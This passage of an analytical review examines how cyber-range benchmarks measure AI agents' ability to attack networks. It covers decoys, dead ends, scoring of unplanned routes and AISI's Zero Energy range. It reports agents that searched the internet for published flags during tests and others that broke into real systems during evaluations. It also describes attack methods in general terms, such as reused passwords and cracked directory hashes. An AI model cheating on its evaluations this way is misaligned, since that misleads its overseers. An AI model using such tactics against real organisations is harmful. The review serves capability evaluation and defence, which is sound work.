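| TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| VulnBot, four models | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

(The table omits TermiAgent with Qwen3-8B because its published results by level add up to 111 machines, not the stated total of 131.)

VulnBot did worse as the number of harmless services rose, though it succeeded only 27 times in all. TermiAgent showed no consistent decline. Using Qwen3-30B, it did much better with seven harmless services than with none. Harmless services are unlikely to have helped, and some of the difference may come from which machines were in each sample.

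TermiBench is therefore weak evidence that harmless services hinder a competent agent. This is unsurprising, because an agent can check eight services one by one. If only one of the eight is a useful lead, the formula puts it at position 4.5 on average, and the agent had five attempts. TermiAgent also had a large library of ready-made attacks. It took over 137 machines with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, but only 91 with GPT-5, so its results seem to have depended more on the surrounding software than on the model's judgement.

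*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer drop. It gave agents 17 tasks with a single vulnerable target each, and seven "blended" tasks with several services, an undisclosed number of them vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, scored 0.412 on the single-target tasks (7 of 17 targets) and 0.263 on the blended ones (5 of 19 targets). GPT-5 mini fell from 0.353 to 0.263, and o4-mini from 0.294 to 0.158.

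Liu and colleagues' task list casts doubt on their claim that harmless services caused the decline. Only two of the seven blended tasks contain harmless services, and those two account for 4 of the 19 vulnerable targets. Their main example is a flaw that several models exploited in isolation but none exploited in a blended task. According to the list, that task has three vulnerable services and no harmless ones.

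Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke into 5 of the 19 targets, but would have broken into about 7.8 at its single-target success rate. Failing on all four targets that ran alongside harmless services would explain only about 1.6 of the 2.8 difference. A shared step budget is a likelier cause of much of the drop. Agents had 80 steps for a single target but 150 for a blended task, which usually had three vulnerable targets, or about 50 steps for each. PACEbench gives better evidence that agents struggled to divide their effort among several targets than that harmless services distracted them.

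Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. The models they evaluated are several generations old, and neither test includes machines that an agent can take over without getting closer to the objective.

### Decoys in company-like networks

*AgentCyberRange*, from June 2026, has far more clutter. Its eight ranges test how far an agent can spread through an internal network. Only 43 of their 156 machines are part of an attack chain, and the other 113 (72%) are decoys or supporting services. A typical range has about 20 machines in three to seven subnets, and the agent can reach the inner subnets only through particular machines it has already taken over. Some ranges also have antivirus software, honeypots or a simulated defender.

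Six AI systems attacked each range three times, with limits of 500 steps and two hours per run. At the lowest information level, an agent received only the entry addresses. The next level added a network map, and the highest added information about specific flaws and other concrete hints, such as where to find leaked credentials. The table gives average success over the three runs.

| Model | Entry addresses | Plus map | Plus concrete hints |
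|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

These figures are the share of targets an agent took over, not end-to-end success rates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

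In a review of failed runs, the researchers found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. The agents often failed to rank machines, as an experienced tester would, by their exposed services, the credentials available and what each machine might lead to.

The search formula may explain why clutter matters more when an agent has to find every useful machine. In a network of 20 machines with five on the chain, roughly the average here, a random search reaches the first useful machine at position 3.5 on average and the last at position m(N + 1)/(m + 1), which is 17.5. At 30 calls per machine, finding the first takes 105 calls and finding all five takes 525, more than the 500-step budget. The real ranges restrict the order of the search and agents don't search at random, but the example shows that clutter can do little harm early in an attack and still prevent an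 agent from finishing.

The experiment doesn't show how much the decoys lowered scores, because the researchers didn't report the number of wasted steps or run the same ranges without decoys. Concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 percentage points, but they also gave it information about flaws and credentials that it would have needed even without decoys. The decoys therefore probably lowered its score by less than 15 points. Even with the hints, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets, so picking the right machine was not its only problem.

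Some decoys were easy to dismiss. In one run, GPT-5.5 quickly ruled out several entry services, including an empty data store. The prompt helped because it included a warning not to spend equal effort on hardened or decoy entry points. An intruder in a real company gets no such warning, though an experienced one would expect many machines to be useless.

### Leaving too early and staying too long

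The agents in *AgentCyberRange* also treated useful machines as dead ends. In one range, the chain starts at a company wiki, which the agent is supposed to take over and search for credentials to a code repository. There it can read another application's source code and find a flaw. The agents got into the wiki but didn't search it systematically. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised penetration-testing agent, failed in the same way.

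A rule that makes agents abandon leads sooner would save steps on decoys, but it would make this kind of failure more common. In another range, GPT-5.5 attacked a messaging service with a standard tool and failed. In a separate run, it wrote its own attack and took over the service. After the failed attack, the service would have looked much like a decoy, and only further effort could have shown that it wasn't one.

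Honeypots catch agents that keep going. *AgentCyberRange* reports that agents repeatedly triggered them and left warnings in the logs. The prompt may have contributed, because it told agents to use as much of the 500-step budget as possible.

### Crowded context

Useless leads can still hinder an agent after it has moved on, because their scan results and error messages remain in its record of the attack. If the record grows too long, the agent's software has to shorten it and may remove something important. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, this compression discarded credentials and scan results. The attacking agent then scanned the same machines again and retried attacks it had already completed.

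Models with small context windows can fail outright. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B often exceeded their context limits on the more complex tasks and stopped. Their limits were 64,000 and 32,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The DeepSeek and Qwen models solved a few single-target tasks but no blended ones.

Mai and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant information more directly. TermiAgent normally keeps a separate branch of notes for each service and attack, and shows the model only the branch it is working on. When they gave Qwen3-30B the whole record instead, it took over 39 machines, down from 118. This is strong evidence that irrelevant notes can make a small model perform worse even when the record is complete.

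They also concluded that selecting notes matters especially on machines with many services, because the agent lost the most successes, nearly 20, on machines with seven harmless services. But the agent had also succeeded most often on those machines, 36 times. It lost about 55% of its successes there and about 73% on the other machines, so the harm from a crowded record was not concentrated on the machines with the most harmless services. Much of the clutter probably came from the agent's own failed attempts, which accumulate even when a machine runs only one service.

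### Whether decoys reproduce natural dead ends

Adding inert decoys to a range makes an agent search and set priorities, which is part of a real attack. But inert decoys don't reproduce natural dead ends, because the agent never has to decide whether access it has gained is worth pursuing. An agent that has learned to skip updated servers could still spend hours on a dead end like the surveyors' print server.

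Suppose an agent needs two calls to dismiss an inert decoy, and 60 calls to break into a real machine and search it. A dead-end branch of three real machines would then take 180 calls, as many as dismissing 90 decoys. Each machine on the branch also gives the agent new access, which looks like progress. A range with as many useless machines as a real company's network would therefore not necessarily take as many calls to search.

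Designers can build more realistic dead ends by adding machines that an agent can take over but that have no useful credentials or connections. Examples are the print server in the surveyors' range and the second web server in MHBench's Equifax replica. Designers could also use some of the chains that Jiang and colleagues' RangeFactory rejected as dead ends, by attaching them to a range that has a working chain. They would first need to check carefully that no agent could complete the rejected chains, since Kimi K3 completed several of them.

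Even these additions would probably be tidier than the dead ends in a real office. A real print server may hold years of documents, old passwords and records of machines that no longer exist, all of which give an agent more to check. A planted one may be almost empty, so an agent can finish searching it in a few minutes. Designers could copy in more files, but they would have to make sure that none of them created an unintended attack route.

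Honeypots and natural dead ends both take up an agent's time after entry, but a honeypot imitates access and may behave oddly on close inspection, while a natural dead end is a real machine. An agent that has learned to spot honeypots won't necessarily recognise a real machine that leads nowhere, so honeypots are no substitute for natural dead ends.

### Agents of late 2026

The strongest agents of late 2026 can get past many unproductive leads. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the AISI range that has no planted route, in all 12 runs. Any dead ends it met didn't keep it from finishing within its budget, but the success rate doesn't show how much effort it wasted on them.

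Other results from 2026 are more compatible with distractions lowering agents' performance. In RangeBench, agents did about 10 points worse on the largest networks than on the smallest, even though the prompt identified the vulnerable services. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw or attack path. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks require an agent to discard many bad ideas, but the success rates don't show how often agents failed because they pursued bad leads rather than because they couldn't exploit a good one.

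Larger budgets probably explain part of the improvement. The 548 calls in the search example exceed a 500-step limit, but they would be a small share of the budget for an agent that can make several thousand. None of these experiments varied the number of exploitable dead ends while keeping the working route the same, so it is unknown how much dead ends still hinder agents. Testers could measure this by adding exploitable dead-end machines to a range a few at a time and recording the calls used on them as well as the success rate, because only the calls would show a difference for an agent that succeeds every time.

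Those calls could still alert the defenders in a company that has them. In the network with 200 leads, a random search tries about 17 useless leads before finding a useful one. If each had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, the agent would have about a 29% chance of being detected before it made any progress, however large its budget.

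## One path or many, and what happens to unplanned solutions

A network is harder to attack when it has dead ends and easier when it has extra working routes. A test range with a single planned route can understate an agent's ability. How much depends on whether the alternative routes in real networks need different skills and whether the testers give credit for a route they didn't plan.

### Chains, alternatives and shared steps

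If an attack has n steps and an agent completes each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole chain with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 0.35. If the network contains three separate chains like this and the agent has time to try them all, it fails only when all three attempts fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁰)³, or about 0.72.

Alternatives help even more if the agent can switch at any step. If it has two independent ways to do each step, it fails a given step one time in a hundred and completes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

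The last column of the next table drops the assumption of independence. In that column, every route has one step that needs a skill the agent has in only one run out of five. In the other four, the agent fails at that step whichever route it takes.

| Ten-step routes in the network | Weaknesses | Success if all steps are independent | Success if every route needs the rare skill |
|---|---|---|---|
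| One chain | 10 | 35% | 8% |
| Two separate chains | 20 | 58% | 12% |
| Three separate chains | 30 | 72% | 15% |
| Two options at every step | 20 | 90% | 18% |

A test with two separate attack chains contains as many weaknesses as a test with one chain and two options at every step, but agents succeed at it much less often. An agent that fails at the ninth step of a separate chain has to start again on the other chain, while an agent with two options at every step only has to try the other option for the ninth.

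If every route requires the rare skill, no arrangement can give more than 20%. A step that every route has to include is a bottleneck, so on a range with a single path, every step is a bottleneck. If an agent is good at everything except one bottleneck, its score will be close to its success rate at that step, and the range in effect tests that one skill.

Real networks also have bottlenecks, such as the choke points that carried more than 80% of the shortest routes in the university directory, but these bottlenecks differ from company to company. An agent that is weak in one skill will therefore fail at some companies and get into others, whereas it will fail every time on a range that requires that skill.

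*AgentCyberRange* suggests that repeated attempts on the same target are not independent. GPT-5.5 took over 31.7% of the network targets in an average run. If every attempt on every target had an independent 31.7% chance of success, the agent would have taken over about 68% of the targets at least once in three runs. The actual figure was 43.9%, because the agent could take over some targets in most runs and others in none. Three different routes to a target would probably help more than three attempts with the same options, but only if at least one route avoids whatever stopped the agent.

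Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, describe a practice machine that stopped their own agent, PentestGPT-V2. The only way in was through an unusual service with no public documentation. The agent picked out the right service but dropped it after three unsuccessful attempts, because its search method treats repeated failure as a sign that a lead is too hard. Dropping the lead would often be sensible in a network with other ways in, but here it meant the agent failed.

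### The Game of Active Directory

The security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains a practice lab called the Game of Active Directory. It has five Windows machines in three domains, which are separately administered parts of a company directory. Its many planted weaknesses combine into several attack routes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* rates the lab as closer to a real company directory than other test networks are. The maintainers keep adding weaknesses, so the published diagrams don't show every route. Happe and Cito considered the diagrams too incomplete to use as a baseline in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025).

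Happe and Cito ran an agent six times for two hours each, with OpenAI's o1 planning the attack and GPT-4o issuing the commands. The agent took over at least one account in every run, but its 11 takeovers involved only five different accounts. It also left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run. The order of its actions varied, but it tended to compromise the same accounts, so the lab's many routes did not give it independent chances of success.

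The agent mostly got in by trying common passwords, cracking password data it had obtained from the directory, and reading shared folders open to guests. It examined the database servers but never exploited the weaknesses it suspected there.

Three files in the shared folders show why alternative paths matter. One was a script containing a password, which the agent recognised whenever it analysed the file. Another was a message that mentioned a possible password as an ordinary word, and the agent missed it. The third held an encrypted password that the agent tried and failed to decrypt. The agent could still get into the lab by other routes, but it would have scored zero on a range whose only path required decrypting that password.

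But alternatives help only if the agent leaves a failing route in time. In every run, the planner set essentially the same task more than about five times in a row, which Happe and Cito call a rabbit hole. One such task was trying to decrypt that password.

These models are now old, and later agents did better. Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed attempts by five earlier systems on three benchmarks. They attributed 16% of the failures to committing too early to one path and 18% to forgetting earlier findings, such as credentials. On the Game of Active Directory, the earlier systems took over at most two of the five machines. PentestGPT-V2, which estimates the difficulty of each lead and switches to another when the estimate is too high, took over four with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

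Deng and colleagues also tested their agent with GPT-5.2, adding its parts one at a time. A basic version took control of two of the five machines, and better tools didn't increase that number. The new search method added a third machine, and a separate memory for findings added a fourth. Five machines provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that the agent's main difficulty was choosing between routes and keeping track of them, not carrying out single attacks.

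PentestGPT-V2 took over the same four machines in all three trials but failed each time on the fifth, a domain controller, which is a server that manages a domain's accounts. According to Deng and colleagues, the agent identified a working chain but ran out of tokens before finishing it. Repeated failure at the same point can therefore come from the token budget as well as from the agent's abilities.

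By May 2026, agents could often take over the whole lab. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five runs each with a deliberately simple attack program of 630 lines. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs. Happe and Cito concluded that networks of this difficulty leave little room to measure further progress. Still, each model had two incomplete runs, so having several routes didn't guarantee complete success.

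In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) looked at how many of the lab's attack techniques agents use. Without special guidance, three Claude Opus models covered 21% to 54% of 14 planted technique categories. They tended to choose familiar attacks. The most capable model, Opus 4.8, never attempted four of the seven longer attack chains dos Santos was looking for.

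With detailed playbooks, the same three models covered 96% to 100% of the categories. Dos Santos wrote the tool that supplies the playbooks, and the playbooks cover the techniques planted in the lab, so the high figures mainly show that models can follow good instructions. The narrow choice of techniques without playbooks is more informative, because it implies that a model's score on a single-path range depends heavily on whether the designers happened to choose a technique the model tends to try.

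### How scoring rules treat an unplanned route

If an agent on the surveyors' range takes the unintended path and reads yesterday's client records on the backup server, its score depends on how the scoring rule treats unplanned solutions.

| Scoring rule | Credit for this run |
|---|---|
| Final objective: "obtain the client records" | Full |
| Final objective: "obtain the records from the database server" | None |
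| Milestones: the three steps of the intended path | 0 of 3 |
| Answer key: the four planted weaknesses | 0 of 4 |
| Answer key that experts extend after reviewing the run | 1 of 5 |

A final objective allows any route, as long as it specifies the effect the testers care about and not the place where they expected it to happen, but it gives no partial credit.

Milestones solve that problem but tie the score to the intended path. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took milestones for ten practice machines from public descriptions of how people had solved them, and scored each agent by the number it reached. The milestones describe results, such as recovering a credential, so an agent may use any tool. But Al-Kaswan and colleagues treat each machine as having a single solution, so an agent that found a shorter one could take full control of a machine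 and still lose marks for the milestones it skipped. This probably mattered little in their test, since the best model reached only 35% of the milestones on average, but it would matter more with the agents of late 2026.

Testers could instead credit every milestone up to the furthest one reached. An agent that jumped directly to the surveyors' database server would then score three out of three, including credit for two steps it never performed. The score would correctly reflect the agent's success but overstate what it had demonstrated.

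Dos Santos' results show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. Unaided Opus 4.8 covered only 54% of the technique categories, but it gained the kind of access that he counts as compromising a domain. It would therefore have passed a test that only required control of any one domain.

Another approach judges how the agent acts. In *PentestJudge* (2025), Caldwell, Harley and colleagues use a language model to check the record of an agent's actions against operational requirements. This can separate a careful attack from a reckless one with the same outcome. Conde and colleagues object that the method still measures whether the agent meets preset criteria, not whether it finds valid flaws.

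### Valid flaws outside the answer key

*AgentCyberRange* grades its two kinds of task differently. In its networks, the grading program checks for markers on each target machine, so an agent gets credit for taking over a target by any route. In its web tasks, the agent has to find and exploit flaws in 15 applications, and the program compares the agent's results with a list of 110 known flaws.

In the web check, the program first confirms that the attack had a real effect, such as reading a secret value from the database. It then compares the web address that the agent attacked with the addresses on the list. If an application has the same type of flaw in three places, the effect alone doesn't show which one the agent found. But the comparison also means that the agent gets no credit for a real flaw at an address that isn't on the list.

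Agents found some publicly known flaws that the list had left out, as well as some new ones. In ComfyUI, a widely used program for building AI image-generation workflows, GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Finding an unknown flaw in popular software is arguably better evidence of ability than exploiting one on a list, but the discovery added nothing to the model's main score. The benchmark's developers checked these findings by hand and reported them separately. They acknowledge that their grading may undercount other valid attack paths.

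In an invented example, two agents exploit the same 18 of 110 listed flaws, and one of them also exploits six valid flaws that aren't listed. Both score 16%, although one found a third more flaws than the other. If the testers add the six to the list, that agent's score rises to 21% (24 of 116), while the other's drops slightly because the list is longer.

Conde and colleagues' May 2026 protocol makes this kind of revision part of the test. Experts first list the flaws they know about in a target. Each entry must be specific enough to identify one flaw, but not so specific that it rules out a valid report from an agent that found the flaw in a different way. The agent then attacks the target and reports everything it finds.

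A language model compares each report with every entry and records all plausible matches. A matching algorithm then makes as many report-entry pairs as possible, using each report and each entry only once. Suppose report A could describe either flaw 1 or flaw 2, while report B could describe only flaw 1. Pairing A with flaw 1 would leave B without credit, so the algorithm pairs A with flaw 2 and B with flaw 1. Duplicate reports of the same flaw receive no extra credit.

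Reports that match no flaw on the list count as false at first. Experts review them periodically, add any valid flaws to the list, and have the program rescore the earlier runs. Conde and colleagues checked the automatic matching on 50 reports that security researchers had already classified. The model they chose, GPT-5.4 Mini, got about one of the 50 wrong on average.

Their experts listed 20 flaws in one of their three targets, a capture-the-flag challenge. This makes it risky to assume that even a small target contains only the flaws its designers intended. Many of the 20 may not lead to the flag, so the list doesn't show that the challenge has 20 solutions.

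No agent found every listed flaw in a single run. Combining the reports from three runs helped some agents much more than others, a difference that a test ending at the first flag would have missed. When the open-source agent Strix ran on Claude Sonnet, combining its reports nearly doubled the share of flaws found, and the reports stayed fairly accurate. PentAGI, another open-source agent running on the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its combined score on one measure fell below its average for single runs.

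The protocol works well for a security audit, where the client wants to know about as many flaws as possible, but less well for measuring attacks. An agent that reports a dozen unconnected flaws could outscore one that combines three to reach the surveyors' client records. Weighting flaws by severity would help, but a flaw's severity alone doesn't show what an attacker could do by combining it with others. Testers measuring attacks would still need a final objective alongside the list.

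### Shortcuts that exist only in the test

Giving credit for every unplanned solution can cause the opposite error. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that breaking a test environment may be easier than solving the intended task. Suppose the program that sets up the surveyors' range leaves a copy of the client records in a temporary folder on the reception PC. An agent could meet the final objective just by opening that file, and its perfect score would be almost no evidence that it can attack a company.

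Shortcuts can also come from outside the network. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that CAISI caught agents searching the internet for the flags and published solutions of a well-known set of hacking puzzles. The Game of Active Directory also has public walkthroughs, which a model may have seen in training. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this in their 2025 logs, such as an agent using a password before finding it, and saw none. That result doesn't cover the models that later took over the whole lab, which are newer.

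*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classifies shortcuts by where they enter a test. An agent might get the answers, see information the testers meant to hide, exploit a predictable way of generating tasks, learn from the grader's responses, or benefit from a fault in the scoring. The classification also records how actively the agent used the shortcut, which is useful because an agent may stumble on a fault without trying to cheat, and its score will still be too high.

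A solution that relies on a builder's mistake can still be valid. One reasonable test is whether the weakness could plausibly exist if a company ran the same network. The surveyors' shared password passes, because real technicians make the same mistake. The stray copy of the records fails, since only the test's setup program would have put it there. An account that the grading program uses to log in to every machine fails for the same reason.

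A shared administrator password is a harder case. The builders of a large range might use one on all its machines to save time. Companies do this too, so an agent that exploits it has carried out a realistic attack. But the agent may have skipped nearly all of a long chain, so its success is poor evidence that it can keep such an attack organised. Testers could record the success, change the passwords and run the agent again. Reporting both results would be better than averaging them, because they measure different things.

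Careful builders also make such mistakes, as the router fault in AISI's Zero Energy range showed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that testers need to read the records of runs because agents may score too high by exploiting the structure of a test, or too low because their instructions conflict with the software around them. With ten runs per model, checking the route behind each success takes little work compared with building the range. It would show whether an agent followed the intended path, found another realistic one or picked up a file that the builders had left behind.

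## Tests in which no attack path was planted

When a range has an intended attack path, testers can compare every successful run with it. Without a planted path, they have no such route for comparison and can't be sure beforehand that any route will work. In 2026, AISI and Irregular both ran tests like this, AISI on a simulated company network and Irregular on real software and devices.

### Zero Energy

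On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Thesis9 reports that the work took five months and included threat modelling, in which designers list the likely attacks and plan defences against them.

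*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three Active Directory forests, which are separate directories with their own accounts and administrators. One is for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network and one for the research department. The defences include single sign-on (one central login for many services), signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, which should close the easy routes that form in real companies when an administrator logs in to an ordinary machine.

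Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the network, but it had no login for any of the company's directories. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain. To prove it had done so, the agent had to recover the hash (a scrambled, stored form) of the password for that domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI told the agents nothing else. A tester can check a hash without knowing how the agent got it, so an agent could earn full credit by any route.

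| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI originally allowed on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some news coverage compared attacking a network with building one when it set those five hours against the five months AISI spent on the range.

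AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, this work drew on protocol analysis (studying how programs talk to each other), the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before. The models are probably not the only reason, since an agent has little need for original research on a weakly defended range with a planted route. Capable models may therefore have had no occasion to attempt it on earlier ranges.

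### What the success rules out

Nobody planted an attack path in the Zero Energy range, yet two models succeeded in all 23 completed runs. This refutes the claim that agents succeed only because somebody has planted a path for them. The models could not have been recalling a published solution, because the range was new, AISI had no solution to publish, and the agents had no internet access.

A planted path may still raise an agent's score, even if the agent can sometimes succeed without one. To test this, AISI would need a second version of the same network with a planted path. The Astra models already succeed every time, so a planted path could only make them faster. GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative to compare, because it never succeeded on the original network and might have succeeded several times with a planted path.

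All 23 successes also come from one network, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate on that network, but very little information about how many other networks of the same quality it could break into. If Zero Energy were a random draw from all such networks, one success in one draw would be compatible with anything from about 3% to 100% of them.

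The test may also have removed only part of the guarantee that the objective can be reached. An agent given an isolated network and a single objective could still infer that its testers expect the objective to be reachable. That inference might help explain why GPT-6 Astra persisted for a median of 42.6 hours.

### The limits of the test

Zorz notes that AISI's technical report gives a lot of space to caveats, which affect different conclusions. For instance, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That limits what the result implies about a member of the public using the released model, but it doesn't affect whether the model can find an unplanned route.

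The lack of a security team is more serious. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to what it found. An agent that experiments on live services usually fails many times, and an advanced alerting system detected repeated attempts when AISI searched its own cloud platform for weaknesses. Over 15 hours, a competent team would have had a reasonable chance of noticing something, but Zero Energy does not estimate how often that would have stopped the attack.

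AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a set of Windows protections, because it worked badly on virtual machines. One of these protections, Credential Guard, isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the machine. The objective was to recover a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard could have mattered a great deal, but only if an agent's route depended on secrets it would have isolated. The machines' security updates also dated from before September 2026, so a company that installed updates promptly might have closed some weaknesses by the time of the tests in November.

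A misconfigured router let an agent's traffic pass as though it came from inside the network. The agent could reach the directory servers and protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. AISI describes this as effectively starting from an assumed compromise, although the agent still had no login.

The router misconfiguration makes the results hard to interpret. Nobody planted it, and real companies make such mistakes, so an agent that used it carried out a realistic attack on the network as it stood. But AISI had spent months trying to secure the network so that an attacker would have to defeat its outer machines first, and the results don't show whether any model could have done that. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

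The objective was narrow, too. An agent could finish without finding any research data, removing it, or keeping its access afterwards.

However, AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them. The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero but which AISI thinks might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

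### New networks and neglected ones

A network with no planted attack path may not closely resemble a real one. Zero Energy has no employees, no cloud services and none of the clutter that builds up over the years. AISI notes that entirely on-premises networks are unusual today. Nobody planted Zero Energy's weaknesses for a test, but they also didn't accumulate over years of use.

| | Planted path | New and hardened, no planted path | Accumulated over years |
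|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | An ordinary company's network |
| Source of the weaknesses | The designers' plan | Flaws in the products and mistakes by the builders | The same, plus old permissions, shared passwords and missed updates |
| Whether a route exists | Yes, and someone has checked | Unknown until someone finds one | Unknown, and varies greatly between companies |
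| Useless leads | As many as the designers add | Probably few | Often a great many |
| Main difficulty for an agent | Completing a long chain | Discovering a weakness nobody knew of | Picking out the few weaknesses that connect |

If the surveying firm replaced its ten-year-old network with a new one built to Zero Energy's standard, none of the old network's seven weaknesses would be there on the first day. The reception PC and the backup server would have different passwords, ordinary staff would have no administrator rights on the file server, and there would be no login left over from an old repair job. An agent would have to discover a new flaw in Windows or the database software, whereas in the old network it only had to try one password on a second machine.

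A mediocre agent could therefore break into the old network and fail on the new one every time, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are poor evidence that a neglected company would be safe from it. The Astra models' successes are better evidence that they could break into such a company, since an agent that can do original research on hardened services can presumably try a reused password. But the successes are not conclusive, because an agent on Zero Energy didn't have to sort through thousands of old files and forgotten accounts. Thesis9 observes that the range's small size could make it either harder or easier than a company's network, because it offers fewer ways in but also less to search.

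In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these cases involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Nobody had planted those weaknesses, so the incidents were, in a sense, accidental tests without a planted attack path.

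In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The criminals often combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In a speech reported earlier that month, Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

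These reports are good evidence that agents can get into real organisations through accumulated weaknesses, without the abilities that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy. We can't estimate a success rate from them, because incident handlers hear about attacks that worked or that somebody noticed, while an agent that searched a company's network and found no route may leave nothing to report.

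NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the Zero Energy result as a warning that the progress of these models has changed the risks facing all organisations. The result is probably most informative for well-run organisations. Weaker agents could already break into a company with an old shared password, but a company that had followed standard advice might have expected that to be enough protection.

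### Whether a route exists at all

The builder of a range with no planted attack path can prove that a route exists by finding one, but proving that none exists is much harder. Even an attack graph of every recorded permission omits forgotten passwords and undiscovered software flaws. Expert attackers who try for a month and fail may also have missed a route.

A network that runs as much complicated software as Zero Energy does probably has some route that an attacker with enough skill and time could follow. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard the easiest route is, but a builder who doesn't know that route can only guess how hard it is.

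This makes a failed run hard to interpret, and repeating the run helps less than one might expect. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 50% chance that a new range contains a route. If it does, the builder thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the skill to use it. With that skill, the agent would succeed in 20% of runs, and without it, the agent would never succeed. Now suppose the agent fails 12 times in a row.

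If a route exists, the probability of 12 failures is 0.5 × 0.8¹² + 0.5, or about 0.53. If no route exists, it is 1. The probability that there is a route has therefore fallen from 50% to

0.53 / (0.53 + 1) ≈ 35%.

More failed runs can't bring the chance of a missed attack path below a third, because an agent without the skill to find one would fail however many times it tried. Even after hundreds of failures, the builder would be unsure whether the network was secure or the agent was weak.

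If any agent succeeds, the range must contain an attack path, and other agents' failures are then evidence about those agents. AISI learned that Zero Energy contained a path when GPT-6 Astra solved it. If AISI had tested only the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have told whether the repeated failures were due to the model or to the lack of a path.

Testers could make their results interpretable by keeping only the ranges with no planted attack path that some agent had solved, but this would restore the guarantee of a solution. The next version of Zero Energy will avoid this at first, because once AISI repairs the router, nobody will know whether there is still a way in from outside until an agent or a person finds one.

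Ranges with no planted attack path are also harder to check for faults. On a designed range, the builders can run the intended attack before the test and find errors such as a mistyped setting. If there is no known attack to run, a broken service can look the same as a well-defended one. The builders can still check that each service works for ordinary users, which would catch many of these faults but not all.

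### FrontierCyber

Irregular has tried to turn tests with no planted flaws into a benchmark by using a large number of them. Its *FrontierCyber* uses tasks on real products, including physical phones, routers, databases and common software libraries, and Irregular doesn't tell the model where to look.

Every task has three fixed parts. The environment is the product and the way Irregular has set it up. The objective is a specific result, such as reading a protected file or running commands on a server. The configuration is the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one task, the model controls a phone app with no special permissions and must obtain a file from the phone's download folder. A program verifies success by checking for a hidden value that becomes available only when the model achieves the objective.

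Some tasks, like RangeFactory's networks, use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw, and the model has to work out how to exploit it. Irregular marks these tasks separately because turning a known flaw into an attack is a different skill from discovering a new flaw.

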